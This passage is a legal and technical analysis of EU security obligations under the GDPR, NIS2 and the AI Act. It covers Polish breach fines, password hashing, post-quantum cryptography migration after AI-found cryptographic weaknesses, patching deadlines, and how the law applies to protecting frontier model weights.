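Morele had also asked the authority to exclude the employees who wrote the analysis, alleging bias. The authority replied that on this reasoning none of its employees could ever handle the case. That was true of its employees, but an outside expert would have solved the problem. With a fine of almost PLN 4 million, an independent report would probably have been worth its price, if only to remove the company's best ground of appeal.

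Morele announced another appeal. According to UODO (2026), the case was still before the Supreme Administrative Court in February 2026, more than seven years after the breach.

### When the company's own documents set the standard

The authority did better in a dispute over a digital archive, which Poland's Supreme Administrative Court decided in *III OSK 445/23* (Naczelny Sąd Administracyjny, 2026). Fortum, which sells electricity and gas in Poland, kept its customer documents in a system run by a contractor, Pika. Fortum complained that searches were slow, so in April 2020 Pika added a server with a database built for fast searching.

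Pika began loading real customer data onto the server on 12 April but left a port open to the internet. Someone copied the database on the night of 15 April, and more than 50 internet addresses had connected to it. Fortum learned of the exposure when two unrelated internet users wrote to say they could see its customers' data. The database held data on about 120,000 customers, including addresses and national identity numbers, and Fortum had to notify 95,711 people.

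In January 2022 the authority fined Fortum PLN 4,911,732 and Pika PLN 250,135. Its case against Fortum rested largely on what Fortum had agreed to and already knew. The data processing contract of May 2018 required encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). Another contract set out a procedure for changes to the system, and Fortum said changes were usually tested before they went live. But Fortum had not supervised this change and had never audited Pika, relying instead on years of cooperation without incidents and on Pika's position as a market leader.

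In October 2022 the Warsaw court annulled both fines because it thought the authority had not established the facts. It wanted more evidence on what Fortum could technically have done, on industry standards for changing computer systems, and on whether an audit would have helped. On 6 February 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court reversed that judgment. According to GRC Report's *Poland's Supreme Administrative Court Revives GDPR Fines Against Fortum & Pika*, the judges held that the authority had already clarified everything relevant. The Warsaw court must now rehear the case and, UODO says, treat the authority's findings of fact as complete.

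This judgment can be reconciled with the 2023 Morele ruling, although it looks like a retreat from it. Whether a big online shop needed two-factor login in 2018 was open to argument, and an expert could have helped to settle it. No expert is needed to establish that a database of identity numbers should not be open to the internet, or that a company should follow its own procedure. A company that writes demanding security rules into its contracts and then ignores them therefore makes a regulator's work easier.

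In a smaller case, the president of the district court in Zgierz, as data controller, had carried out a risk assessment and identified the risk of probation officers losing storage media with personal data on them, but had not adopted adequate measures to address it. According to UODO, the Supreme Administrative Court noted that encrypted media were inexpensive and that the district court had the knowledge to introduce them. The decisive failing was the lack of protection for the data once the media were lost, rather than the failure to prevent the loss. The judges considered both cost and availability, as Article 32 requires, without having to define the state of the art.

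Poland's data protection authority, UODO, gave McDonald's one of the country's largest fines of 2025 for failing to check a supplier. McDonald's had hired a public relations firm to run its shift-scheduling system without verifying that the firm had the skills and safeguards to protect employees' data. Thousands of staff records became publicly accessible, according to UODO.

### A duty to test from the first day

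Virgin Mobile's Polish business reported in 2019 that an intruder had obtained the data of more than 114,000 pay-as-you-go customers. Poland's data protection authority, UODO, fined the company PLN 1,968,524, largely because it had not regularly tested its security. After the first court proceedings, UODO reduced the fine to PLN 1,599,395. UODO's *The controller should regularly assess and test the security measures in place* (2026) reports that the Supreme Administrative Court upheld that amount on 7 May 2026.

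The judges agreed that the company needed a system of regular testing from 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. They allowed no grace period. Companies had already had two years to prepare, since the GDPR entered into force in May 2016. The infringement lasted almost 26 months, until the company obtained a certification on 22 July 2020.

The authority treated Virgin Mobile's reporting of the breach as a neutral factor because the law required it, and the court agreed.

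### The pattern across borders

When a company operates in several EU countries, the data protection authority where it has its main establishment normally leads the procedure for fining it and consults the other authorities. The EDPB keeps a public register of the final decisions and commissioned a digest of those on security, *One-Stop-Shop case digest on Security of Processing and Data Breach Notification* (Kosta, 2023). Kosta analysed the decisions as an outside expert, so the conclusions are not the EDPB's official position.

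The EDPB's digest started from 62 decisions that had Article 32 as their main legal reference and focused on the most significant. It is therefore a guide to what authorities find important, but it cannot be used to estimate how often companies are fined.

Werry, Ridgway and colleagues summarise the digest for companies in *Data Protection Rulings by European Regulators Offer Insights Into Their Security Expectations*. Most of the cases began with an outside attack, and the others mainly involved poor systems or human error. The regulators' expectations are similar to those in the Polish cases: encryption in storage and in transit, logs that record who did what, individual accounts with two-factor or multi-factor authentication, and regular checks on contractors. The digest also recommends using fictitious or anonymised data for IT testing. Fortum's customers would have been protected if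 Pika had tested its new server with such data.

The authorities' expectations are most specific on passwords. A website should run each user's password through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse, and store only the result, not the plain-text password. When a user logs in, the site repeats the calculation and compares the results. An attacker who steals the stored values has to guess passwords and run each guess through the same function.

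Data protection authorities expect companies to avoid hashing passwords with MD5 or SHA-1. These old hash functions were designed to be fast, so an attacker with modern graphics cards can test billions of guesses a second. Authorities accept bcrypt, scrypt and Argon2, which deliberately make each guess slow or memory-intensive. A user logging in will barely notice a delay of a tenth of a second, but it adds up for an attacker making a billion guesses.

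The standard for storing passwords has clearly risen, since MD5 was once normal, but it does not require anything exotic. Bcrypt dates from 1999, scrypt from 2009 and Argon2 from 2015, so even the newest was eight years old when Kosta completed the digest. The authorities referred companies to guidance on strong passwords from Germany's cybersecurity agency and the French data protection authority, using non-binding advice as the standard, as in the Morele case.

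On multi-factor login, these decisions require less than a careful reading of the state of the art would. Werry and colleagues mention two-factor and multi-factor authentication without ranking the methods, and Morele fell short because it had no second factor at all. The cases offer little to show that a company using codes sent by text message has broken the law, but they also don't establish that such codes are still enough in 2026.

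### How long the process takes

The table compares the date when each company could have known about a measure with the dates of the breach and the rulings. For Morele, the first date is the date of the guidance the authority cited. For Virgin Mobile, it is the date of the GDPR, which mentions regular testing in Article 32, and for Fortum, it is the date of the contract with Pika.

| | Morele.net | Virgin Mobile | Fortum |
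|---|---|---|---|
| Main failing | No two-factor login, poor monitoring | No regular testing | Unsupervised change to a system, exposed database |
| Source of the expectation | OWASP and other guidance, 2017 editions | GDPR, adopted 27 April 2016 | Contract of 14 May 2018 |
| Breach | 2018 | Reported in 2019 | 15–16 April 2020 |
| First fine | 10 September 2019 | By 2021 | 19 January 2022 |
| Latest court ruling | 16 September 2024, appeal pending in February 2026 | 7 May 2026, final | 6 February 2026, sent back to Warsaw |
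| From source to breach | About 1 year | About 3 years | 23 months |
| From breach to first fine | About 1 year | 2 years or less | 21 months |
| From breach to latest ruling | About 6 years | About 7 years | Almost 5 years and 10 months |

UODO gives 2022 as the year of Virgin Mobile's first fine, but the Warsaw court's docket number is from 2021, so the fine must date from 2021 or earlier. In the Morele case, 2017 is only the year of the editions that UODO cited. The Polish edition of ISO/IEC 27001, for example, adopts an international text from 2013, so the gap between recommendation and breach was probably longer than a year.

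In all three cases the courts took much longer than the authority. By the time a fine has survived every appeal, the technology in the case is likely six or seven years old. The 2026 Virgin Mobile ruling is good evidence of what a phone company had to do in 2018. For a security lead reading it in December 2026, it is a minimum that has probably risen since.

Slow litigation also makes the law look more settled than it is. Someone who read only the first Morele judgment, from 2020, would have concluded that a Polish regulator could assess security without an expert. That conclusion was wrong by 2023 but apparently correct again in 2024.

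### Do regulators judge with hindsight?

After a breach, the weakness the attacker exploited is known, and it is easy to believe that the company should have fixed it. An authority can also make the cruder mistake of judging the company against technology that did not exist at the time.

There is little sign in these cases of the cruder mistake of judging security by standards that came later. The login guidance cited against Morele came out before the attack, Fortum's contract predated the breach by almost two years, and bcrypt was already old when the digest appeared. Only the method of calculating Morele's second fine was newer than the breach. The authority applied the EDPB's May 2023 guidelines for the first time, to a breach from 2018. This affected the size of the fine but not the security that Morele should have had.

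The subtler problem of hindsight is harder to rule out. The authority's staff analysed Morele's safeguards more than four years after the attack, knowing exactly how it had happened. They concluded that the company could have detected the intruder with better monitoring. That may well be right, but four months of increased traffic are much easier to notice once you know a thief was in the network.

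Morele introduced two-factor login after the breach, and the authority saw the timing as a sign that the company had failed to provide it earlier. Taken too far, this reasoning would punish companies for improving their security, although the authority also reduced the fine because Morele had acted to end the infringement. It is better to use a later repair only as evidence that the measure was feasible, and to look elsewhere for evidence that it was already needed.

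A fair test is whether an inspector visiting the company the day before the attack, with only the documents then available, would have recorded the same failing. The finding in the Zgierz case passes easily, because the controller had already recorded the risk. The Fortum finding also passes, because the company's own procedures described how to make the change safely. In Morele, the finding on the lack of two-factor login probably passes, given the 2017 guidance. The finding on monitoring is less certain, because an inspector could have seen that the company had no good way of reacting to unusual traffic but would not have known how much this mattered.

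The authority could make hindsight bias easier to detect by giving the date of each source it relies on and explaining what the measure would have cost at the time. Using an independent expert is another safeguard, although the expert would also know the outcome.

### Do they act only after a breach?

The complaint that authorities wait for a breach before acting has better support. Every case in the table began with a breach report, and the EDPB's digest consists largely of such cases. The Polish authority, UODO, says it received more than 22,000 breach reports in 2025 and inspected 56 organisations, and some of those inspections may have followed a breach. The number of organisations inspected has risen from 33 in 2023, but a Polish company that has poor security and has not had a breach is still very unlikely to be inspected.

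The legal duty does not depend on a breach. When it defended the Fortum fine, the authority told the Supreme Administrative Court that it does not impose fines merely because a breach has occurred. The leak only prompted the investigation, and the authority said it could have examined Fortum's security without one. Virgin Mobile's infringement began on 25 May 2018, before the breach that it reported in 2019, but in practice the authority opened its case only after that report.

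A regulator with limited staff has good reason to start with breach reports, because they identify organisations where something has gone wrong, but it does not fine most of those organisations. The Polish authority imposed 32 fines in 2025, for all kinds of infringement. Two fines unrelated to weak security made up about 70% of the total amount. The largest fine of the year, PLN 27 million, was against the Polish post office for misusing the population register in a failed attempt to hold a postal election. The other, PLN 18.4 million, was against ING Bank for scanning identity cards without checking whether it needed to.

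Because authorities rely on breaches for their cases, they publish many examples of measures that failed and few of measures that an inspector examined and found good enough. A security lead can use these cases to list mistakes to avoid, but will struggle to tell from them how much spending is enough. The reliance on breaches also means that pressure to adopt a new defence often comes after attackers have shown why it is needed.

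NIS2 is meant to correct this for the most important organisations. Under Article 32 of the directive, authorities can carry out random checks and regular security audits of "essential" entities without waiting for an incident. For "important" entities, Article 33 lets authorities act only once they have evidence or an indication of non-compliance, so their supervision will probably be much like supervision under the GDPR.

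The GDPR cases also suggest that courts could take years to interpret NIS2. Germany's NIS2 security duties have applied only since December 2025. If a German case from that month took as long as Fortum's, the country's highest administrative court would first rule on it in autumn 2031, and might then send it back for reconsideration.

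## What the duty requires when attacks improve

A court that rules in 2031 on a hospital's security in 2026 will ask what security measures the hospital should have had at the time. The hospital has to answer that question in 2026, while attackers are still improving. None of the EU's security clauses specifies how much more an organisation must do when attackers improve.

### Three ways a better attack changes the duty

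Article 32 of the GDPR ties the required level of security to the likelihood and severity of harm, so security that was once adequate may become too weak when attacks improve. For example, if new software lets criminals try ten times as many hospitals for the same money, each hospital is more likely to suffer a breach even if its own systems have not changed.

A better attack can also make an existing defence obsolete, so that an organisation keeps paying for something that no longer protects it. Text-message codes, for example, do little good once attackers can relay them through a fake login page.

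The third effect takes longer. Once an attack is common, companies develop products to stop it, and prices tend to fall as more customers buy them. The state of the art then includes a new measure, and it becomes harder to argue that the measure costs too much.

The risk rises as soon as a new attack works, but a good defence may take months or years to appear.

### A scheme with numbers

Purely as an illustration, suppose the hospital group with two million patient records decides that it can tolerate one successful break-in every ten years, or 0.1 a year. If criminals make N serious attempts a year, its measures must stop at least 1 − 0.1/N of them. With ten attempts a year, that is 99%. Suppose also that the best defences on the market stop 99.9%.

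The hospital must then reach the share that the risk warrants or the share that available defences can achieve, whichever is lower. Cost may justify falling slightly below that share.

| Serious attempts a year | Share the risk calls for | Share the best defences stop | Required share, before cost | Expected break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99.9% | 99% | 1 in ten years |
| 50 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 1 in ten years |
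| 100 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1 in ten years |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1 a year |

The duty rises from 99% at 10 attempts a year to 99.8% at 50. At both levels, defence is ahead of attack, and the hospital can meet the duty without buying the best product available.

At 100 attempts a year, defence and attack are evenly matched. The hospital needs the best defence available and can justify using less only on grounds of cost. Blocking 99.9% of attempts instead of 99.8% prevents 0.1 break-ins a year. If each break-in would do €5 million of harm to patients, the improvement is worth about €500,000 a year. A hospital could reasonably refuse to pay €2 million a year for it, but not €50,000.

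At 1,000 attempts a year, the hospital would need a defence that stops 99.99% of them to keep break-ins to the one every ten years it had decided to tolerate. The best defence on the market stops 99.9%, and the clause requires nothing better than that. The hospital can therefore comply fully and still expect one break-in every year, ten times as many as it had decided to tolerate.

The same gap can open if attacks become more effective instead of more frequent. If a new technique cuts the share of attacks that the best defence blocks from 99.9% to 99%, the hospital should expect one break-in a year from only 100 attempts. It still has to use the best measures it can get at a reasonable cost, but those measures now block a smaller share of attacks, so the required figure falls even though the danger has grown.

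Real security teams cannot measure their defences this precisely. Attempts are also not independent, since a technique that works on one hospital will probably work on another with the same software. A lawyer could also object that Article 32 contains no "lower of" rule, because the state of the art limits only the choice of measures and does not guarantee that the processing may go ahead.

### What fills the gap

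The organisation can often close the gap without a new product by reducing the risk. If the hospital takes its record system off the open internet and attempts fall from 1,000 a year to 100, the risk again requires 99.9% protection, which available defences can provide. Deleting old files also helps, because a break-in then harms fewer people.

Under the GDPR, a controller planning high-risk processing must first write a data protection impact assessment, which describes the processing, its risks and the planned safeguards. If the assessment shows a high risk that the controller cannot sufficiently reduce, Article 36 requires it to consult the data protection authority before processing starts. An authority that thinks the processing would break the law has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and six more in complex cases. It can also use its general powers, which include banning the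 processing.

Article 36 fits new processing better than it fits a system that has already been running for years when attacks improve. But Article 35(11) requires the controller, where necessary, to review its processing against the assessment, at least when the risk changes. If that review shows a high remaining risk, the safer course is to consult the authority, although the phrase "prior to processing" in Article 36 leaves room to argue that the controller has no duty to do so.

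An authority is unlikely to order a hospital to switch off its patient records, since doctors need them to treat people safely. It could instead order the hospital to keep some records offline, such as psychiatric files. A ban would be easier to justify against a company that builds advertising profiles, because nobody's treatment depends on those profiles.

NIS2 has no equivalent of Article 36. An organisation that has taken proportionate measures carries on with whatever risk remains. The annex to Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, which covers cloud and other digital businesses, requires a business to take additional measures and accept the residual risk if no patch is available. Its management, or someone with authority to manage risks, must approve that acceptance. The Atomic Energy Act in the Kalkar case was much stricter and required the authority to refuse the permit.

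Sometimes no measure can restore the lost protection. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, warns in *Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) that an organisation cannot later secure confidential data that an attacker has already taken or recorded. A ban on further processing would not help the people concerned either.

### Cryptography: a defence that is ahead for now

Most encrypted connections have long relied on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and store it to decrypt once such a computer exists. The US National Security Agency (NSA) believes adversaries are already recording traffic for this purpose, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI speeds up Europe’s post-quantum encryption race* (2026).

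The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a rule of thumb that adds the number of years the data must stay secret to the number of years the migration will take. If the total is longer than the time until a suitable quantum computer exists, the organisation is already late. If the hospital's records must stay secret for 30 years and its migration takes four, traffic it sends just before the migration ends in 2030 needs protection until 2060. A login code that expires after ten minutes needs protection only for those ten minutes.

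Defences are available, including the US standards ML-KEM for agreeing on a secret key and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Defence is therefore ahead of attack here, and the duty depends on the risk and the cost of switching.

The European Commission says Member States should start switching to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2026 and move critical infrastructure as soon as possible, by the end of 2030 at the latest. Encryption Consulting's *EU Defines Clear Roadmap for Post Quantum Cryptography Transition by 2035* gives 2035 as the date for medium- and low-risk systems.

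These dates do not bind companies directly. They come from a first high-level roadmap that the NIS Cooperation Group (2025), made up of national authorities, the Commission and ENISA, wrote for the Member States. But an authority could use the roadmap as evidence of what a careful organisation should have known, as the Polish authority used OWASP's list against Morele. A hospital would also be wrong to treat 2030 as a guaranteed grace period, because Article 32 does not mention it and the EU's wording is "as soon as possible".

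How soon an organisation must adopt post-quantum cryptography depends on what it is used for. Key exchange is urgent because attackers can record traffic now and decrypt it later, and on the web the change often needs only a software update. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that about 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. Signatures are less urgent, because an attacker has to forge them in real time. They are also harder to replace, and Da Pieve (2026), in slides for the Commission, considers none of the current post-quantum signature schemes ideal. A hospital whose patient portal still lacks post-quantum key exchange in 2027 will therefore find it harder to defend its conduct than one that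 has not yet replaced its signatures.

### The withdrawal of HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard on quantum-resistant signatures, and experts had reviewed it for two years. In July 2026, an Anthropic model working with one researcher found an attack that effectively halves its key strength. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage. According to PostQuantum.com, HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

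Halving a key's strength in bits cuts the attacker's work by far more than half. Breaking a scheme with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and breaking one with 64 bits takes about 2⁶⁴. At a trillion steps a second, the first would take around ten billion billion years and the second about seven months.

This attack made HAWK obsolete before anyone had deployed it, so nobody's legal duty changed. It supports the German view that a technique should be proven in practice before it counts as state of the art. A company that had adopted HAWK early, because it was new and promising, would have had to replace it within the year. But experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness, so a good reputation among experts is weaker evidence of security now that AI models can search for attacks.

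### The lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers based on results from one of its models. They are about lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. One describes a new quantum attack that runs in "quasi-polynomial" time, so the work grows much more slowly than in older attacks as the problem gets bigger.

Such an attack can be important and still harmless, as two invented formulas show. Suppose the older attack takes 2^(n/10) steps for a problem of size n, and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 1,000, the older attack takes 2^100 steps and the new one about 2^990, so nobody would use the new one. At n = 1,000,000, the older attack takes 2^100,000 steps and the new one only about 2^7,900.

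The real standards are at the small end of the size range. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says the new attack would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, and compares this with an estimated 2²⁵⁶ electrons in the universe. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, also concludes that earlier attacks on the standards need far less computation, though they are still far out of reach. The panel expects the new attack to improve, but it is unclear whether the improvements will ever make the standards easier to break.

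A hospital that uses ML-KEM therefore does not have to replace it. Delaying the switch from older systems because of these papers would be a mistake, since a quantum computer could break those systems with far less effort. The papers do strengthen the case for the precautions the panel recommends, which are the highest security level each application can support, systems whose algorithms can be replaced quickly, and hybrids.

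A hybrid runs two different key exchanges and combines their results into one key, so an attacker has to break both. If each had a 10% chance of failing within 20 years, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1%. BSI and ANSSI also recommend hybrids, which makes it hard to dismiss them as an unusual extra precaution.

### A weakness that nobody will name

On 2 December the NSA gave a more serious warning that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Cornelißen, 2026, *NSA drängt zum Umstieg auf Post-Quanten-Krypto*). The agency told operators and makers of US national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI explained three days later that their researchers had found these weaknesses,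 which are separate from the lattice papers. As of 5 December there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in use.

Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but declined to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He expected it to remain a matter of national security and did not think criminals could exploit it.

The agencies agreed that organisations should migrate, but gave different advice on timing:

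- NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk systems, although it remains confident in its own post-quantum standards.
- The NCSC had advised organisations on 2 December to stay on their existing timelines after the lattice papers, as Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, reports. The next day it kept the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, but Whitehouse insisted that the deadlines "aren't optional".
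- ANSSI also kept its 2030 target for sensitive systems. It will require protection against quantum attacks before it approves the most critical products from 2027, and other products from 2028.
- The Commission shares the NSA's concerns and kept 2030 as well, according to Gaveas (2026), in *Κομισιόν*.
- BSI recommended a rapid switch, because public or secret results might endanger existing methods, as Unternehmen-Heute's *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* reports. Claessens (2026), in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*, adds that the German authorities do not rule out shorter deadlines.

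A hospital can learn from the warning that its risk has risen, but not which defence has become obsolete. It cannot replace an algorithm without knowing which one to replace, and a court should not expect it to. Product liability law similarly counts only knowledge that was accessible. But the warning was public, so a hospital that had planned to start migrating in 2029 now needs a reason to keep that date.

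It is also uncertain whether post-quantum cryptography would fix the unnamed weaknesses. If one of them were in a method for encrypting stored files, for example, a new key exchange would not help. The agencies know more than they have published, so their advice is still the best evidence available, but following it may not remove the whole risk.

Recorded traffic makes it harder to choose the date by which to judge security measures. Suppose an attacker records the hospital's traffic in January 2027 and decrypts it in 2037. If the law still allows a claim by then, a court would probably examine the measures in place in January 2027, when the hospital lost control of the data. The claimant could cite official warnings that were only a month old in January 2027.

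The law may soon become more specific for some organisations. In November the Commission proposed a Quantum Act that would help prepare digital systems for post-quantum cryptography, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Quantum Act to target encryption, supply chains, and new investment push* (2026). Netzwoche's *EU-Kommission legt Gesetz zur Förderung der Quantenindustrie vor* (2026) reports that the draft includes new requirements for public IT purchases. ANSSI's approval rules could have an effect beyond their legal scope, because suppliers who want French approval will have to build post-quantum cryptography into their products, and other customers can then buy those products.

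### Patching: five days from fix to attack

Migrating a hospital's cryptography takes years, while installing a software patch can take minutes. But attackers can study the patch to work out which flaw it repairs.

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), word leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation.

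Before the fixes came out, attackers who knew about the flaws had an advantage over defenders. Consulting the authority under Article 36 of the GDPR would have been useless, since it can take eight weeks to answer. Limiting access reduced the risk at once, without anybody's permission, but it also reduced the availability of data, which Article 32 protects too. A newspaper can close its comment section for two days with little harm, but a hospital that closes its record system may endanger patients.

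Once the fixes were released, defenders had the advantage again, and their duty was to install the fixes in time. EU law mostly does not specify how many days this allows. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 requires businesses to apply patches within a reasonable time, after testing them. Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which covers banks and other financial firms, requires each firm to set its own deadlines and a procedure for when it misses them. Britain's Cyber Essentials certification has long set a 14-day deadline for fixing serious flaws, but it is voluntary.

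The period of exposure is roughly the time a company takes to patch, minus the time attackers take to build a working attack. If attackers need 30 days, a company that patches in 14 days is never exposed. If they need five, the same company is exposed for nine days, and one that patches in seven days is exposed for two. What counts as a reasonable time to patch has therefore become shorter, even though the company patches as quickly as before.

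One incident is weak evidence for a new general deadline, particularly since the early leak may have given attackers a head start. Very fast patching is also risky, because an untested update can take down a system that patients depend on. It makes more sense to set the deadline by how exposed a system is. A server that anyone on the internet can reach may need a critical fix the same day, or temporary protection until testing is finished, while an isolated laboratory computer can usually wait for the monthly update.

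The NCSC has warned that AI is uncovering long-standing weaknesses that attackers can exploit. Its *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment. Like other non-binding guidance, the warning sets no legal deadline, but it could be evidence that an organisation should have known the risk was rising.

Companies that write their own software can also use AI defensively, by running the same kind of audit that found the PHP flaws. Because such audits are available, they probably already belong to the state of the art under TeleTrusT's market test. Whether a company must run one depends on the risk and the price. A software firm that stores millions of health records would have to explain why it had never run one, while a dental practice that buys all its software can reasonably leave the audits to its suppliers.

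### When to review the measures

Article 24(1) of the GDPR requires controllers to review and update their measures where necessary. Article 32(1)(d) also requires, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing, assessing and evaluating how effective the security measures are. The two duties overlap but cover different failures. Even if tests show that the text-message codes work as intended, the hospital may still need to review whether it should be using them.

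"Where necessary" means that an annual review may not be enough. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 is clearer, requiring the businesses it covers to review their risk assessments at least once a year and after significant incidents or significant changes in their operations or risks. A hospital group outside that regulation could sensibly adopt the same rule.

The reaction times in the table are suggestions, and no law sets them.

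| Event | Example | When to react | What to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers can exploit a flaw in software the organisation uses | PHP, October 2026 | The same day | Patch, add temporary protection or limit access |
| Experts break a technique the organisation uses | HAWK, if anyone had deployed it | Within days | Where it is in use and what can replace it |
| An agency changes its advice | The NSA's warning of 2 December 2026 | Within two weeks | Whether the order and dates of planned work still make sense |
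| Researchers publish a theoretical attack | The lattice papers | At the next scheduled review, unless an agency advises otherwise | Whether to add a precaution such as a hybrid |
| A stronger defence becomes much cheaper | Post-quantum key exchange in a routine software update | Before the next budget | Whether the old reason for rejecting it still holds |
| The organisation's own exposure grows | A merger that adds a million patients | Before the change | Whether the existing measures fit the new risk |

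News headlines are a poor reason to change security measures. In early December, after CNBC reported the lattice papers and the NSA's warning together and used the word "crack", rumours spread that no encryption was safe. A hospital that paused its move to ML-KEM in response would have become less secure. The statements from BSI, ANSSI and the NCSC, available within days, were much more useful.

A review can properly end with no change, as long as someone records why. After that week's events, a half-page record would be enough for the hospital. The hospital could note that its portal already uses a hybrid key exchange, that its backup transfers to a second site do not, that the supplier offers an update in February, and that the IT director has brought this work forward from 2029.

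To write even that half page, the hospital has to know which algorithms it uses and where. The TeleTrusT guide *Kryptoagilität* (Fehenberger, Abou Nasser and colleagues, 2026) includes a section on keeping an inventory of an organisation's cryptography. Such an inventory is hard to complete because suppliers often control the keys, certificates and software, and a hospital may have to ask dozens of them. But without it, the hospital cannot tell which warnings concern its own systems. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) treats this kind of preparation as more urgent than before, warning that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to and that organisations have to keep pace.

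## Applying the standard to frontier model weights

A company that trains frontier AI models has to predict which protections a regulator or court will later expect for its model weights. The weights are easy to carry away because a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

Before working out how advanced its protection must be, the company has to know which law requires any.

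### Which clause covers stolen weights

Article 32 of the GDPR applies only if the weights contain personal data. In its Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB said this must be assessed case by case. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data, by examining the model directly or by querying it, is insignificant. A few months earlier, Hamburg's data protection authority had argued that a language model stores no personal data at all. Experiments support the EDPB's caution. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues got the language model GPT-2 to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data. A thief who holds the weights can try far more ways of extracting data than a customer who can only query the model.

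Even where Article 32 applies, a court would ask what the leak could do to the people whose data the model had memorised, which for most of them is probably very little. The bigger danger is that the thief uses the model, for example to attack a power company. Article 32 refers to risks to "natural persons" in general, so a lawyer could try to bring the victims of that attack within it. But Article 32(2) concentrates on the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, and a power cut is a very different kind of harm.

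NIS2 applies to listed sectors, and AI development is not one of them. It covers Amazon, Google and Microsoft as cloud providers. A developer that only sells access to its own model over the internet might also count as a cloud provider, because the directive's recitals treat software as a service as a form of cloud computing. NIS2 also covers research organisations that aim to exploit their results commercially, which might include some AI labs. If NIS2 applies to a company, the security duty covers the systems the company uses for its own operations, including the servers that hold the model weights.

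Article 15 of the AI Act protects high-risk systems, and its requirements will not apply before December 2027. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model usually uses the model through the developer's servers and never holds the weights, so the company's duty under Article 15 cannot protect them.

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act fits frontier model weights best. It requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115 lists model theft, accidental leakage and unauthorised releases among the risks, and suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

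| Clause | Does it cover weights? | Harm that sets the level of protection | Role of the state of the art |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | Only if they contain personal data | What the leak does to people | A factor |
| NIS2, Article 21 | Only if the developer belongs to a listed sector | Incidents that affect its services and those who rely on them | A factor |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Only as part of a high-risk system | Manipulation and failure of the system | A factor, through Article 8(1) |
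| AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Large-scale harm from the most capable models | Not mentioned |

Article 55(1)(d), the provision that covers weights best, is therefore not strictly a state of the art clause. Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to test their models with tools "reflecting the state of the art", and a provider could argue that the legislature deliberately left the phrase out of point (d). "Adequate" would then mean enough for the risk, regardless of what technology is available.

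That argument could backfire, because courts must consider what is available and what it costs under the GDPR and NIS2, but Article 55(1)(d) mentions neither. If the best defences on the market still leave a dangerous model easy to steal, a provider can hardly call its protection adequate just because nobody sells anything better. Recital 115 softens this a little, since it calls for measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved".

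The Act is also unclear about models still in development. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but Recital 115 provides for protection "along the entire model lifecycle", though only "if appropriate". This uncertainty matters because weights can be most valuable to a thief before release, when no competitor has anything like them.

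### How the Code of Practice defines the state of the art

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) ranks measures in three grades. "Best practice" is what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks at a given time. The "state of the art" is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The third grade is "more innovative" measures, which go beyond the state of the art. A measure from any grade can be "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for its purpose.

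Best practice resembles the lowest tier of the German scale, the generally accepted rules of technology, but a much smaller group, the providers themselves, decides what counts. The chairs who led the drafting assumed there would be only about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A protection that most providers neglected would not be best practice. Morele made a similar argument when it said its security matched that of other Polish retailers.

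The Code's "state of the art" does not depend on acceptance, so it avoids this problem. It falls between the German state of the art and the stricter state of science and technology. Research at the forefront can count before anyone sells a product based on it, whereas TeleTrusT and the EDPB consider what is available on the market. However, the Code's definition does not mention testing. Marburger would require successful tests first, and HAWK shows why that condition is useful.

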